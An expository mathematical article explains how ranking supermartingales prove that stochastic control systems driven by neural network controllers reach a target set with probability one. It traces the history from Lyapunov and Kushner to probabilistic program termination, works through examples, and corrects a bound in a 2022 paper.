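# Proving that a random system under a neural controller settles with probability one

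## The feedback loop, the property and the assumptions

A controller reads the state of a system, such as a robot or a vehicle, and chooses an action that should bring the system to a desired condition and hold it there. Engineers have long written controllers by hand, but increasingly they train a neural network to do the job, usually by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the network by trial and error to increase its reward. High reward in training is only weak evidence that the controller will work from an unusual starting position or through a long run of bad luck. Stability verification aims to prove that the system will settle in the desired condition with probability one, from every starting state and despite random disturbances.

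A common test case is the inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor has to balance upright. Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021), in *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales*, studied a noisy version. With their parameter values filled in, one time step reads

v′ = 0.9v + 0.75 sin θ + 8u + 0.002ω₁

θ′ = θ + 0.05v′ + 0.005ω₂

where θ is the angle from upright, v the angular velocity and u the motor's torque, clipped to lie between −1 and 1. The sine term is gravity, which pulls the rod away from the vertical. The random numbers ω₁ and ω₂ lie between −1 and 1, with values near zero the most likely. A neural network with two hidden layers of 128 units chooses the torque. The question is whether the pendulum, started anywhere with |θ| + |v| ≤ 0.5, gets to the region |θ| + |v| ≤ 0.2 and remains there.

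### Why simulation is not enough

Simulating the pendulum many times can give an upper bound on its probability of failure. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) derives such a bound by treating each run as an independent draw that either succeeds or fails, and by assuming that the simulator matches reality exactly. If all n runs succeed, the bound is 1 − δ^(1/n), where δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. For 10,000 successful runs of 1,000 steps each and δ = 1%, the bound is about 0.046%. This is good enough for many purposes, and it holds however complicated the robot is. But the bound never reaches zero, it covers only 1,000 steps, and it applies to starts drawn at random, so there may still be a small region of starts from which the pendulum fails.

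Simulation's most serious limitation is that it covers only a finite time. Suppose that under some policy the pendulum has a one-in-a-billion chance at each step of falling for good. The 10,000 runs contain ten million steps in total, so there is only about a 1% chance that they would include a fall. Simulation can therefore hardly distinguish this policy, under which the pendulum eventually falls with probability one, from a policy that keeps it up forever.

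More refined statistics do not remove the difficulty. In *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, Tangri and Calliess (2026) use recorded runs to decide whether a newly trained policy may replace an old one. Their guarantee covers an unlimited sequence of replacements and holds with high probability. It concerns the expected discounted cost, in which a cost incurred t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, for some γ below 1. Since every recording stops at some step H, they add γᴴ·c/(1 − γ), the most that all later steps could contribute if each had the maximum cost c. This term is finite because of the discounting, and it grows without limit as γ approaches 1 and the far future comes to count in full.

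A proof about all starts and all times therefore needs a mathematical model of the system rather than samples. According to the survey *Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation*, formal verification can prove the absence of failures because the model is known, but it often scales badly because it has to consider every possible execution. One way to avoid following executions is to use a certificate. In *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, Abate (2025) describes a certificate as a function of the state that obeys rules chosen to imply the desired property. For the pendulum, it would be a function whose value falls on average at each step until the rod is nearly upright.

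### The loop and its trajectories

Write x for the state, u for the action and ω for the disturbance, the random input that enters the system at each step. The next state is

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ, ωₜ), with uₜ = π(xₜ),

or, without the time indices, x′ = f(x, π(x), ω). The function f is the dynamics, and π is the policy, that is, the controller seen as a function from states to actions. Each ωₜ comes from a probability distribution d, and the states lie in a state space X. Dynamics, policy and disturbance together form a stochastic feedback loop.

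Once the starting state x is fixed, the sequence ω₀, ω₁, ω₂, … is the only source of randomness. Each sequence produces exactly one trajectory, so the distribution d determines the probability of events that concern whole infinite trajectories. Pₓ denotes this probability for trajectories starting at x, and Eₓ denotes the corresponding expectation (average). Neither requires a distribution over starting states. A claim that an event has probability 1 under Pₓ for every x covers even rare bad starting states, whereas the simulation bound averages over them.

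An event happens almost surely if it has probability one, a slightly weaker condition than always happening. Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates*, give the example of a robot 10 units from its target. In the simplest version, each step takes it 0.01 closer with probability 3/4 and 0.01 further away with probability 1/4, and it stops once it is within 1 unit. An endless run of backward steps is conceivable and would keep the robot away for ever, but it has probability zero, and the robot arrives almost surely.

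The hitting time of a set S is the first step at which the trajectory enters S, or infinity if it never does. The trajectory reaches S almost surely if its hitting time is finite with probability one. In the robot example, the expected change in distance over one step is ¾·(−0.01) + ¼·(0.01) = −0.005, so the distance falls on average, although it rises at a quarter of the steps. A supermartingale is a random sequence whose expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, never exceeds its present value. *Some Basic Ideas in Stochastic Stability* (Kushner, 1974) compares it to a gambler's fortune in an unfair game, where the gambler can win single rounds but the fortune drifts down or stays level on average.

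### Reaching, staying and approaching

Let Xₛ be the stabilisation set, the set of states that the system should reach and remain in. Let dist(x, Xₛ) be the distance from x to this set, measured by adding up the absolute differences of the coordinates. Lechner and colleagues call Xₛ almost-surely asymptotically stable if, for every starting state x in X,

Pₓ[ dist(xₜ, Xₛ) → 0 as t → ∞ ] = 1.

They took the notion from Kushner's 1965 paper, where the target was a single point, the origin. A single point is rarely a sensible target under noise. Kushner remarks that a system can converge to a point only if the random effects die away as it gets near, and he did not expect this to be common. In an experiment by Lechner and colleagues on a two-dimensional system, the trained policy brings the state to one point only when there are no disturbances.

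The definition places the limit inside the probability, so it concerns the long-run behavior of single trajectories. This is a stronger requirement than that the probability of being far from Xₛ at time t tends to zero. Suppose a system is knocked out of the set at step t with probability 1/t, independently of earlier knocks, and returns one step later. The probability of finding it outside tends to zero. But the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite, so by the second Borel–Cantelli lemma the system almost surely leaves the set infinitely often.

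Reaching the set depends only on the hitting time. A system can reach Xₛ, leave it and return indefinitely, which Kushner calls recurrence. A trajectory stays in Xₛ if it is outside the set at only finitely many steps, so that from some step on it never leaves. This property is called persistence. A trajectory can also approach the set without entering it. For example, if Xₛ is the interval [−0.4, 0.4] and the rule is x′ = 0.4 + (x − 0.4)/2 for x above 0.4, a trajectory that starts above 0.4 halves its distance to the interval at each step but never enters it.

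Persistence implies stability in the sense of the definition, since the distance is exactly zero from some step on. Reaching implies persistence if the system cannot leave Xₛ once it is inside. In that case it suffices to prove that every start leads into the set with probability one, and Lechner states the task this way in *Closed-loop Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks and Stochastic Control Systems*, a set of slides for a talk. Ansaripour, Chatterjee and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Provably Stabilizing Neural Controllers for Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, call reaching and stability equivalent under this condition. That is slightly too strong, because a system can be stable without reaching the set. If the system with the halving rule stands still inside the interval and follows the mirrored rule below −0.4, it satisfies the definition but never enters the interval from outside.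 This error doesn't affect proofs that a given system is stable, but it matters for the question of whether every stable system has a certificate.

### What the proofs assume

The state space X is compact, which here means bounded and including its own boundary. A finite grid can therefore cover X so that every state lies within a chosen distance of some grid point. Compactness also guarantees that a continuous function on X has a lowest value, so adding a large enough constant makes a learned continuous function nonnegative. The system must also never leave X, because a computer checks the certificate's conditions only there.

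The dynamics f and the policy π are Lipschitz continuous. A function g is Lipschitz continuous if there is a constant L, called a Lipschitz constant, such that the distance between g(x) and g(y) is at most L times the distance between x and y, for all x and y. Lipschitz continuity makes a finite check possible because a condition that holds at a grid point by a large enough margin also holds at all nearby states.

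Ordinary neural networks meet this requirement. Each layer first multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a constant vector. This step stretches distances by at most a fixed factor, which is the largest column sum of absolute weights if distance is the sum of absolute differences. The layer then applies an activation function to each coordinate. The ReLU function max(0, z) has slope 0 or 1, and the slope of tanh lies between 0 and 1, so neither stretches distances. Multiplying the factors of all the layers gives a Lipschitz constant for the network, but it can be much larger than necessary because the layers may stretch different directions.

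The disturbances are independent from one step to the next and follow one known distribution. Independence makes the loop a Markov process, whose future depends on the present state and not on how the system got there. A condition on a single step from each state can therefore constrain whole trajectories. A gust of wind that lasts several steps violates independence, though a modeller can often fix this by making the wind part of the state. Computing the expected next value of a certificate requires knowing the distribution. If the real disturbances follow another distribution, the proof may no longer apply; Giacobbe and colleagues stress that existing guarantees of this kind depend on a model fixed at design time. Lechner and colleagues also assume that the components of ω are independent of one another, but only to make the computation efficient.

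The stabilisation set has a non-empty interior, meaning it contains a small ball and not just isolated points or a thin curve. This condition is needed for numerical reasons, because near an equilibrium the quantities to be compared become so small that rounding errors make the comparison unreliable. Earlier methods for systems without noise either assumed that some neighbourhood of the origin was stable or skipped the check there.

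The method of Lechner and colleagues also assumes that the set Xₛ is closed under the dynamics, meaning that from any state in Xₛ, the next state is also in Xₛ, whatever disturbance occurs. The follow-up paper *Learning Stabilizing Policies in Stochastic Control Systems* (2022) presents this assumption as a substitute for a neighbourhood already known to be stable. It is the hardest of the assumptions to defend. Ansaripour and colleagues object that for a pendulum it amounts to supposing that a balancing policy already exists, and they treat sets that the system can leave.

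Unless the code contains a correction that the printed equations omit, the pendulum benchmark violates two assumptions of the theorem it illustrates. At θ = 0.2 and v = 0, the rod is on the edge of the stabilisation set. The motor must give the rod speed to bring the angle back, but each unit of speed adds 1 to |θ| + |v| and takes only 0.05 off the angle. The next value of |θ| + |v| is therefore at least 0.2 + 0.005ω₂, which exceeds 0.2 half the time, so the system can leave the stabilisation set whatever the policy. The same calculation at θ = 0.5 shows that it can leave the state space as well. The benchmark can still show that the algorithm finds and checks a function, but it is poor evidence that this pendulum is stable.

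Unlike the other assumptions, compactness and the Lipschitz condition on f are ones that Ansaripour and colleagues require only for the learning algorithm. In their place, the underlying theorem requires a limit on how far the system can move in one step and a Lipschitz certificate.

### A system small enough to check by hand

A one-dimensional example satisfies every assumption and keeps the arithmetic short. Its dynamics are

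x′ = x + u + 0.1ω,

with ω uniform on [−1, 1]. The policy is π(x) = −0.5x, the state space is X = [−1, 1] and the stabilisation set is Xₛ = [−0.4, 0.4]. Substituting the policy gives the loop

x′ = 0.5x + 0.1ω.

The policy is linear and can be written as a neural network with two ReLU units, since −0.5x = −0.5·max(0, x) + 0.5·max(0, −x). Its true Lipschitz constant is 0.5. The product of the layer factors is 2 × 0.5 = 1, so the layer-by-layer bound is twice the true constant even for a network this small.

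The system cannot leave either set once it is inside. From a state in [−1, 1], the largest possible next value is 0.5·1 + 0.1 = 0.6, and by symmetry the smallest is −0.6. From a state in [−0.4, 0.4], the next value lies between −0.3 and 0.3, because 0.5·0.4 + 0.1 = 0.3. The state space is compact, the stabilisation set has an interior, and the disturbances are independent with a known distribution.

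From x = 0.8 the next state is uniform on [0.3, 0.5], so the hitting time of Xₛ is 1 with probability one half. From x = 0 the next state is uniform on [−0.1, 0.1]. The disturbance is as strong at the origin as anywhere else, so the system never comes to rest there, which is why the target is an interval.

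## 1965 to 2021: Lyapunov functions for random systems

In 1892, the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov introduced the use of a function of the state to prove that a system without noise is stable. Suppose the next state is x′ = f(x). A Lyapunov function V is nonnegative and falls at every step outside the target, so V(f(x)) < V(x). It is like the energy of a pendulum with friction, which falls until the pendulum hangs still.

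To prove that this works, let k(x) = V(x) − V(f(x)) be the drop in V over one step from x. Since V can't go below zero, the drops along a trajectory add up to at most V(x₀), however long it runs, so they shrink to zero. If k is continuous and the trajectory stays in a bounded region, the state approaches the set where k is zero. For the rule x′ = 0.5x and V(x) = |x|, the drop is |x|/2, which is zero only at the origin, so every trajectory converges to the origin.

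### Kushner's stochastic version

Under noise V may rise after a bad disturbance, so in his 1965 paper, *On the Stability of Stochastic Dynamical Systems*, Kushner asked only for a fall in expectation. R. C. Bucy published related work on supermartingales in the same year. Kushner and Tobias, in *On the Stability of Randomly Sampled Systems*, state the basic result for discrete time. Suppose V is nonnegative and

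Eₓ[V(x₁)] − V(x) = −k(x) ≤ 0 for every x.

Then V(xₜ) converges with probability one, k(xₜ) tends to zero with probability one, and for any λ > 0

Pₓ[ V(xₜ) ≥ λ for some t ] ≤ V(x)/λ.

The argument for k is the same as before. The expected total of all the drops is at most V(x), so the total is finite with probability one, and its terms must tend to zero. The last inequality can be illustrated by a gambler who starts with 1 coin, may not go into debt, and plays a game where the odds are against him. His chance of ever holding 10 coins is at most 1/10. If it were higher, he could stop on reaching 10 and expect to leave with more than he brought.

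Without noise, a trajectory that starts where V is below λ never leaves that region. Noise can push some trajectories out, and the inequality limits how many. This limit matters when the expected decrease holds only near the target. The course notes *Stochastic stability* give a modern form of the theorem for this case, in which a trajectory from x₀ converges with probability at least 1 − V(x₀)/λ. For trajectories to converge with probability one from every starting point, the decrease has to hold over the whole state space.

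Whether a Lyapunov proof succeeds can depend on the choice of V. Kushner and Tobias studied feedback loops that read the state at random times. In the simplest case, the next state is x′ = Ax, where the random factor A is drawn again at each step. The function V(x) = |x|ˢ proves convergence to zero if the average of |A|ˢ is below 1 for some s > 0. Suppose A is 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability. The average of |A|ˢ is then 1.25 for s = 2, exactly 1 for s = 1, and about 0.97 for s = ½. Choosing s = ½ therefore proves that the state converges to zero with probability one, while s = 2 fails because the average of x² grows without limit.

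In their numerical results, one loop was unstable under regular sampling whenever the interval exceeded 1.42, but it remained stable under random intervals averaging 1, even when some were longer than 1.42. In another case, a little randomness slightly stabilised a loop that was unstable without it, which they could not fully explain.

Later theory also loosened the requirement that V fall in expectation at each step. *Lyapunov Criterion for Stochastic Systems and Its Applications in Distributed Computation* (Qin, Cao and Anderson, 2019) requires a decrease only after a finite number of steps. This helps even in systems without noise. For example, the rule (a, b) → (b, a/2) takes (0, 1) to (1, 0) and then to (0, ½). The sum |a| + |b| stays the same on the first step but halves every two steps.

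### Three conditions that suit a neural network badly

For a stabilisation set Xₛ, Lechner and colleagues list the usual requirements on a stochastic Lyapunov function. It has to be continuous and satisfy

- E[V(x′)] < V(x) for every x outside Xₛ,
- V(x) > 0 for every x outside Xₛ,
- V(x) = 0 for every x in Xₛ.

For the one-dimensional loop x′ = 0.5x + 0.1ω from the previous section, with Xₛ = [−0.4, 0.4], the distance to the set, V(x) = max(0, |x| − 0.4), is such a function. From x = 0.8, the next state is in the set half the time, where V is zero. Otherwise V averages 0.05, so V falls from 0.4 to an expected 0.025. From x = 1, it falls from 0.6 to an expected 0.1.

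A neural network can't easily satisfy the requirement that V be zero on the set. Training reduces an error averaged over many sample points, and it typically leaves small errors, each of which would violate the condition. Multiplying the network's output by the distance to Xₛ would force the zeros, but the expected decrease of V would still be hard to check near the boundary. Since V can't become negative, its expected decrease at x is at most V(x), which approaches zero near the set if V is continuous and zero on it. In the example, the decrease is at most 0.01 at x = 0.41 and at most 0.0001 at x = 0.4001. A check on a finite grid needs some margin at every grid point, but the available margin shrinks to zero near the boundary.

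The zero condition isn't needed for almost-sure asymptotic stability. If the state space is compact and the system cannot leave Xₛ, then continuity, nonnegativity and the strict expected decrease imply convergence with probability one. The zero condition also makes a trajectory that starts close to the set unlikely ever to stray far from it, because V(x)/λ is then small. This property is useful, but the definition doesn't require it.

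A decrease that shrinks to zero also fails to bound the hitting time. Under the rule from the previous section that halves the distance to the set at each step, the distance V satisfies all three conditions, yet a trajectory from x = 1 never reaches the set. The decrease still bounds the number of steps spent at or beyond a fixed distance from the set. At distance 0.01 or more, each step lowers V by at least 0.005, and V starts at 0.6, so there can be at most 120 such steps (in fact there are 6). As this threshold approaches zero, the bound goes to infinity.

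The remedy is to require V to decrease on average by at least some fixed ε > 0 at each step outside the set. Since V starts at V(x) and can't fall below zero, the average time to reach the set is at most V(x)/ε. Kushner gave this bound in 1974, and Kushner's *Stochastic Stability and the Design of Feedback Controls* has a version for continuous time and a compact state space. Lechner and colleagues present their method as the first to bound the stabilisation time, but Kushner had already bounded the average time. The required decrease also means that V must be at least ε everywhere outside the set, so a continuous V can't be zero on the boundary and the zero condition has to be dropped.

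### Early numerical methods

None of this theory provides a method for finding V for a given nonlinear system. Before 2022, only a few researchers had tried to automate the search for V in systems with random disturbances, and they did so by dividing the state space into finitely many cells.

Crespo and Sun (2003), in *Stochastic Optimal Control via Bellman's Principle*, designed controllers this way. Their algorithm starts with the cells of the target and works backwards. For the cells around the target, it computes where each action would probably lead, using a Gaussian approximation over a short time. Among the actions with a high probability of entering the target, it picks the one that minimizes the control objective. It then adds the solved cells to the target and repeats. In one example, a block slides with friction on a shaking foundation, and the algorithm chooses among 11 levels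 of force in each of 625 cells. The controller kept 82% of the probability inside the region, compared with 67% without control. In a long enough simulation, all of the probability leaves the region, which Crespo and Sun attribute to modelling unbounded noise on a bounded region.

Crespo and Sun did not prove stability, and they call a rigorous study of the method's stability "still elusive". Lechner and colleagues say the work requires every sample path to reach the target within a fixed time. That description seems too strong, since Crespo and Sun link one step to the next only "in the sense of maximum probability".

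Vaidya (2015), in *Stochastic Stability Analysis of Discrete Time System Using Lyapunov Measure*, aimed at verification but used a different kind of certificate, called a Lyapunov measure. If the dynamics are pictured as carrying sand around the state space, a Lyapunov measure is a way of spreading the sand so that, after one step, every region away from the equilibrium holds less than a fraction γ < 1 of the sand it held before. The amount of sand outside any neighbourhood of the equilibrium then shrinks geometrically, so almost every starting state converges to the equilibrium with probability one. "Almost every" means that the exceptions have total volume zero. The theory assumes that noise does not disturb the equilibrium and that some neighbourhood of it is already known to be stable.

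To make the method computable, Vaidya divides the space into cells and lets the noise take only finitely many values. Test points in each cell are used to estimate what fraction of it moves to each cell, and these fractions form a matrix. If the powers of the matrix, restricted to the cells away from the equilibrium, tend to zero, the system has "coarse" stability, which permits traps smaller than a cell. Suppose that states between 0.74 and 0.76 stay there forever, while the rest of the cell [0.7, 0.8] moves on to the equilibrium. The matrix records that 20% of the cell stays at each step, and the powers of 0.2 tend to zero. The calculation treats the remaining states as if they were spread across the whole cell again after each step, so the trapped states appear to escape. Finer cells would expose this trap, though perhaps not a smaller one, and the number of cells grows exponentially with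 the number of state variables.

### Proofs that randomised programs halt

Computer scientists were meanwhile working on what turned out to be nearly the same problem. To show that an ordinary program halts, one can use a ranking function, an idea from Floyd's work in 1967. It assigns each state of the program a nonnegative number that falls by at least a fixed amount at every step, so the program must stop. This fails for programs that make random choices, such as

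```
while n > 0:
    roll a die
    if it shows 6:  n := n + 2
    otherwise:      n := n − 1
```

where n starts as a positive whole number. An endless run of sixes would keep the loop going for ever, so no function can fall on every possible run.

In 2013, Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan introduced ranking supermartingales, which have to fall by at least ε per step, but only on average. V(n) = n is one for the dice program. Its expected change per roll is (5/6)·(−1) + (1/6)·2 = −½, so ε = ½. The program therefore halts with probability one, and from n = 10 it takes at most 10/½ = 20 rolls on average.

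Finding such a function can be mechanical. One writes V(n) = an + b with unknown a and b. The expected change is −a/2, so any a ≥ 2ε and b ≥ 0 satisfy the conditions. For programs with many variables, the conditions become a larger system of inequalities. Lechner and colleagues report that the early methods solved these systems by linear programming when the function was linear, and by semidefinite programming, a related kind of optimisation over matrices, when it was a polynomial.

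Fioriti and Hermanns in 2015 and Chatterjee and colleagues in 2016 added results on completeness and running time. The core completeness argument takes a program that halts after a finite average number of steps from every state. Let V be the average number of steps remaining. Each step lowers V by exactly 1 in expectation, so V is a ranking supermartingale. If the program above instead tossed a fair coin and changed n by +1 or −1, it would still halt with probability one, but its average running time would be infinite. It would therefore have no ranking supermartingale, since having one implies a finite average running time.

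The program's variables correspond directly to the state of the control system, and halting corresponds to entry into the stabilisation set. A program that has halted doesn't start again, so the system must likewise be unable to leave the set. In 2016 Chakarov and colleagues studied persistence, where the system can leave the set. The search by linear or semidefinite programming did not carry over to control, because it relies on simple formulas for both the program and V. In 2021 Abate, Giacobbe and Roy learned ranking supermartingales as neural networks, but with a single hidden layer and for a restricted class of programs.

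### Neural Lyapunov functions without noise

Semidefinite programming can find polynomial Lyapunov functions for systems with polynomial dynamics, but Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo showed in 2011 that even some simple stable systems of this kind have none. Neural networks can represent many more shapes of function.

Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause trained such a network in 2018. They laid a grid over the state space, trained the network to satisfy the decrease condition at as many grid points as possible, and then verified the result. In 2019, Chang, Roohi and Gao added a learner-verifier loop, in which a learner trains a candidate V and a verifier searches for states where V fails to decrease. The verifier returns any such state to the learner as a counterexample, and the loop ends when the verifier can show that none remain. The learner can use any heuristic, because the guarantee comes from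 the verifier alone. According to Ansaripour and colleagues, researchers in this line of work often train the network for V and the policy together.

Lechner and colleagues reused both the grid and the loop, but the verifiers don't work for systems with noise. Without noise, the verifier has to compare V(x) with V(f(x)), which takes two runs of the network at each state. With noise, it has to compare V(x) with the expected value of V(f(x, π(x), ω)), an integral over all disturbances. This integral can be computed with elementary geometry for the function max(0, |x| − 0.4), but there is generally no usable formula for a network with hundreds of units and several random inputs.

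The verifier needs an upper bound on the expected value of V at the next state, and the bound must hold with certainty. Replacing the disturbance by its average can give the wrong answer. If x′ = Ax and A is 1.5 or −1.5 with equal probability, the average next state is zero, yet |x| grows by half at every step. Requiring V to fall for every possible disturbance would be sound but would reject the dice program, where a six always raises n. Averaging over sampled disturbances is good enough for training but not for a proof. Suppose that one disturbance in a thousand raises V by 1,000 and all the others lower it by 0.5. V then rises by about 0.5 on average, but there is a 90% chance that 100 samples will all show it falling. Lechner and colleagues knew of no earlier work that computed a certain upper bound on the expectation for neural networks.

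## 2022: ranking supermartingales as proofs of stability

Lechner and colleagues, in the paper they published at the AAAI conference in 2022, turned the ranking supermartingale from a proof that programs halt into a proof that control systems settle. For a stabilisation set Xₛ, a ranking supermartingale (RSM) is a continuous function V on the state space X with two properties:

- V(x) ≥ 0 for every x in X, and
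- there is a fixed ε > 0 such that E[V(f(x, π(x), ω))] ≤ V(x) − ε for every x outside Xₛ.

The expectation averages over a single draw of the disturbance ω.

Their Theorem 1 assumes that X is compact, that f and π are Lipschitz continuous, and that Xₛ has a non-empty interior and is closed under the dynamics. Under these assumptions, if an RSM for Xₛ exists, Xₛ is almost-surely asymptotically stable.

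### A certificate made by hand

The one-dimensional loop x′ = 0.5x + 0.1ω, with ω uniform on [−1, 1] and Xₛ = [−0.4, 0.4], has a very simple RSM, namely V(x) = |x|. Take a state x above 0.4. Halving it leaves more than 0.2, and the disturbance can remove at most 0.1, so the next state is still positive. Its average is 0.5x, because the disturbance averages zero. The same holds with signs reversed below −0.4. So for every x outside the set,

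E[V(x′)] = 0.5|x|,

and V falls on average by 0.5|x|, which is more than 0.2. Both conditions hold with ε = 0.2, and the theorem gives stability.

The previous section's Lyapunov function for this loop, max(0, |x| − 0.4), is not an RSM, because its expected decrease vanishes near the boundary of the set. Outside the set it differs from |x| only by the constant 0.4, but inside it is zero. At x = 0.41 the next state lies well inside the set, so the function falls by only 0.01, while |x| falls by 0.205 on average.

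Inside the set, V can rise, and the proof has to account for this. At the origin, for example, |x| is 0 and its expected next value is 0.05.

### The proof

Fix a starting state x₀ outside Xₛ, and let T be the hitting time of Xₛ. The aim is to show that T is infinite with probability zero.

The proof begins by defining Zⱼ, which equals V(xⱼ) until the trajectory enters the set at time T and stays at V(x_T) from then on. How V changes after entry therefore doesn't affect Zⱼ.

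Now compare Zⱼ with Zⱼ₊₁. If the trajectory has already entered by step j, nothing changes. If it has not, then xⱼ is outside Xₛ, and the RSM condition makes the value fall by at least ε on average. This holds whatever happened earlier, because the disturbances are independent. The second case has probability P(T > j), and averaging over both cases gives

E[Zⱼ₊₁] ≤ E[Zⱼ] − ε·P(T > j).

Adding up these inequalities for the first n steps gives

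E[Zₙ] ≤ V(x₀) − ε·[P(T > 0) + P(T > 1) + … + P(T > n − 1)].

Since V is nonnegative, the left side is at least zero. The sum in brackets is therefore at most V(x₀)/ε. This holds for every n, so it also holds for the infinite sum:

P(T > 0) + P(T > 1) + P(T > 2) + … ≤ V(x₀)/ε.

The terms of a convergent series tend to zero, so P(T > j) tends to zero as j grows. A trajectory that never enters Xₛ has T > j for every j, so P(T = ∞) is at most P(T > j) for every j and must be zero. The system therefore reaches Xₛ with probability one.

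Once the system reaches Xₛ at step T, it stays there, because Xₛ is closed under the dynamics. Its distance to Xₛ is zero from then on, so the distance tends to zero with probability one, as the definition of stability requires. If x₀ is already in Xₛ, this argument alone proves stability.

The function V starts at V(x₀), falls by at least ε per step on average, and can't go below zero. V may rise on some steps, but the average decrease can't continue forever.

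### Which assumptions the proof uses

The theorem assumes compactness and Lipschitz continuity, but this proof uses neither, nor does it use the interior of Xₛ. V only has to be regular enough for its expected value to be defined, so it need not be continuous. The robot from the first section can move arbitrarily far away, so its state space is not compact, but the proof still applies with the distance to the target as V.

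Lechner and colleagues need compactness and the Lipschitz constants for a different theorem, which justifies checking a learned V at finitely many grid points. Compactness can also help find ε. Suppose a continuous V falls in expectation at every state outside Xₛ or on its boundary. These states form a compact set, and the expected decrease is continuous and positive on it. The decrease therefore has a positive minimum, which can serve as ε.

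The proof uses closedness only in its last step. Without it, the rest of the argument still proves that the system reaches Xₛ with probability one, but the system might then leave. Žikelić (2023), in *Automated Verification and Control of Infinite State Stochastic Systems*, presents the result in this form, as a theorem about reaching a target set. He also remarks that the neural Lyapunov methods for systems without noise, which assume that the system can't leave the region, "essentially study reachability". That seems true of Theorem 1 as well, since the RSM proves that the system reaches Xₛ, but the theorem assumes that it stays there.

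The central inequality is older than its use for neural controllers. Gordon Foster used it in 1953 in work on queues, for Markov processes with countably many states. The corresponding result in the analysis of randomised algorithms is the additive drift theorem, which researchers have rediscovered many times under various names, according to *Drift Analysis* (2017). The version by Lechner and colleagues differs slightly from those for programs. In *Algorithmic Analysis of Qualitative and Quantitative Termination Problems for Affine Probabilistic Programs*, Chatterjee, Fu and colleagues (2015) stop the process when the certificate drops below zero. Lechner and colleagues stop it when the state enters a given set, whatever the certificate's value there. This suits control, where the engineer chooses the target before finding the certificate.

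### The average time to reach the set

The sum in the proof is also the average hitting time, so the proof yields Kushner's bound on that time as well. If a trajectory enters the set at step 3, then T > j holds for j = 0, 1 and 2, which is three values of j. In general T equals the number of j for which T > j, and taking averages gives

E[T] = P(T > 0) + P(T > 1) + P(T > 2) + … ≤ V(x₀)/ε.

For the one-dimensional loop started at x₀ = 1, the bound is 1/0.2 = 5 steps, but the true time is at most 2. The first step leads to a state between 0.4 and 0.6, and the second leads to a state of at most 0.5·0.6 + 0.1 = 0.4.

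The bound is too high for two reasons. First, it is calculated as if V fell to zero, but V is still positive on entry. *Theory of Stochastic Drift* (2024) sharpens the bound by subtracting the average value on entry, E[T] ≤ (V(x₀) − E[V(x_T)])/ε. Here that average is 0.25, so the bound improves to 0.75/0.2 = 3.75 steps. The remaining gap arises because the bound uses the worst-case decrease over all states, ε = 0.2, for every step, although V falls by 0.5 on average in the first step and by 0.25 in the second.

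When neither kind of waste occurs, the bound is exact. The robot starts 10 units from its target, stops at a distance of 1, and gets closer by an average of 0.005 per step wherever it is. If V is the distance minus 1, it is zero on arrival and the bound is 9/0.005 = 1,800 steps, which is the true average. If V is the distance itself, the bound is 2,000 steps. Both functions prove that the robot arrives, but the lower one gives a better estimate of the average arrival time.

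Lechner and colleagues make learned certificates nonnegative by adding a constant m. Choosing m larger than necessary doesn't invalidate the proof of stability, but each unit of excess adds 1/ε steps to the time bound.

For the pendulum, Lechner and colleagues drew the bound as a contour map over angle and angular velocity. Since the bound at x is V(x)/ε, its contours are the level curves of V. The bound on first entry would still hold even though the pendulum can leave the stabilisation set. But under the printed equations the pendulum can also leave the state space, where nobody has checked V, so strictly speaking, the map doesn't give a valid bound for that system.

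### The chance of a long delay

An average says little about bad cases, and an engineer may want to know how likely the system is to be still outside the set after, say, 1,000 steps. Markov's inequality gives a first answer. If a nonnegative quantity averages 5, it can't be 100 or more with a probability above 5%, since that alone would push the average above 5. Applied to T, this gives the second bound of Lechner and colleagues:

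P(T ≥ t) ≤ V(x₀)/(ε·t).

This bound holds for every RSM but shrinks slowly, since waiting ten times as long only reduces it by a factor of ten. Bounding the average of a higher power Tᵏ would give a bound that shrinks like 1/tᵏ. *Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops* (2024) traces this approach for programs to work from 2019, and notes that the resulting bounds are still weaker in the long run than exponential ones.

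The third bound is exponential and needs an extra assumption, a limit on how much can happen in one step. Its proof, which follows Chatterjee and colleagues, adds back to Z what the RSM condition guarantees it will lose:

Yⱼ = Zⱼ + ε·min(j, T).

Before entry, Z falls by at least ε per step on average, while the added term grows by exactly ε. After entry, both stay constant. The expected next value of Y therefore never exceeds its current value, so Y is a supermartingale.

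Suppose the system has not entered the set before step t, so that T ≥ t. Then Yₜ = Zₜ + εt, which is at least εt because Z is nonnegative. Y started at V(x₀), so it has risen by at least εt − V(x₀). For large t this is a long climb for a process that drifts down or stays level on average. Azuma's inequality, from 1967, limits the chance of such a climb. If no step of a supermartingale changes it by more than b, the probability that it rises by λ or more within t steps is at most exp(−λ²/(2tb²)). With λ = εt − V(x₀), this gives

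P(T ≥ t) ≤ exp(−(εt − V(x₀))²/(2tb²)) for t > V(x₀)/ε.

Multiplying out the square and dropping a term that only helps gives the simpler form in the paper,

P(T ≥ t) ≤ exp(ε·V(x₀)/b²) · exp(−t·ε²/(2b²)).

The simpler form is uninformative for moderate t, because it exceeds 1 until t passes 2V(x₀)/ε, twice the bound on the average time. In the robot example, each step changes the distance by 0.01, so b = 0.01 + 0.005 = 0.015. For the probability that the robot needs 2,500 steps or more, Markov's inequality gives an upper bound of 72%, and the unsimplified exponential bound gives about 0.002%. The simpler form is still far above 1 at that point and falls below 1 only after 3,600 steps.

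### A correction to the exponential bound

What remains is to choose b, and here the paper contains a mistake. Lechner and colleagues define c as the greatest distance between two consecutive states. In the proof they then take c as a limit on the change of V between two consecutive states, and conclude that b = c + ε. But a short move can change V a great deal if V is steep. If L_V is a Lipschitz constant of V, a move of length c can change V by as much as L_V·c. The right choice is therefore

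b = L_V·c + ε,

and the bound should read

P(T ≥ t) ≤ exp(ε·V(x₀)/(L_V·c + ε)²) · exp(−t·ε²/(2(L_V·c + ε)²)).

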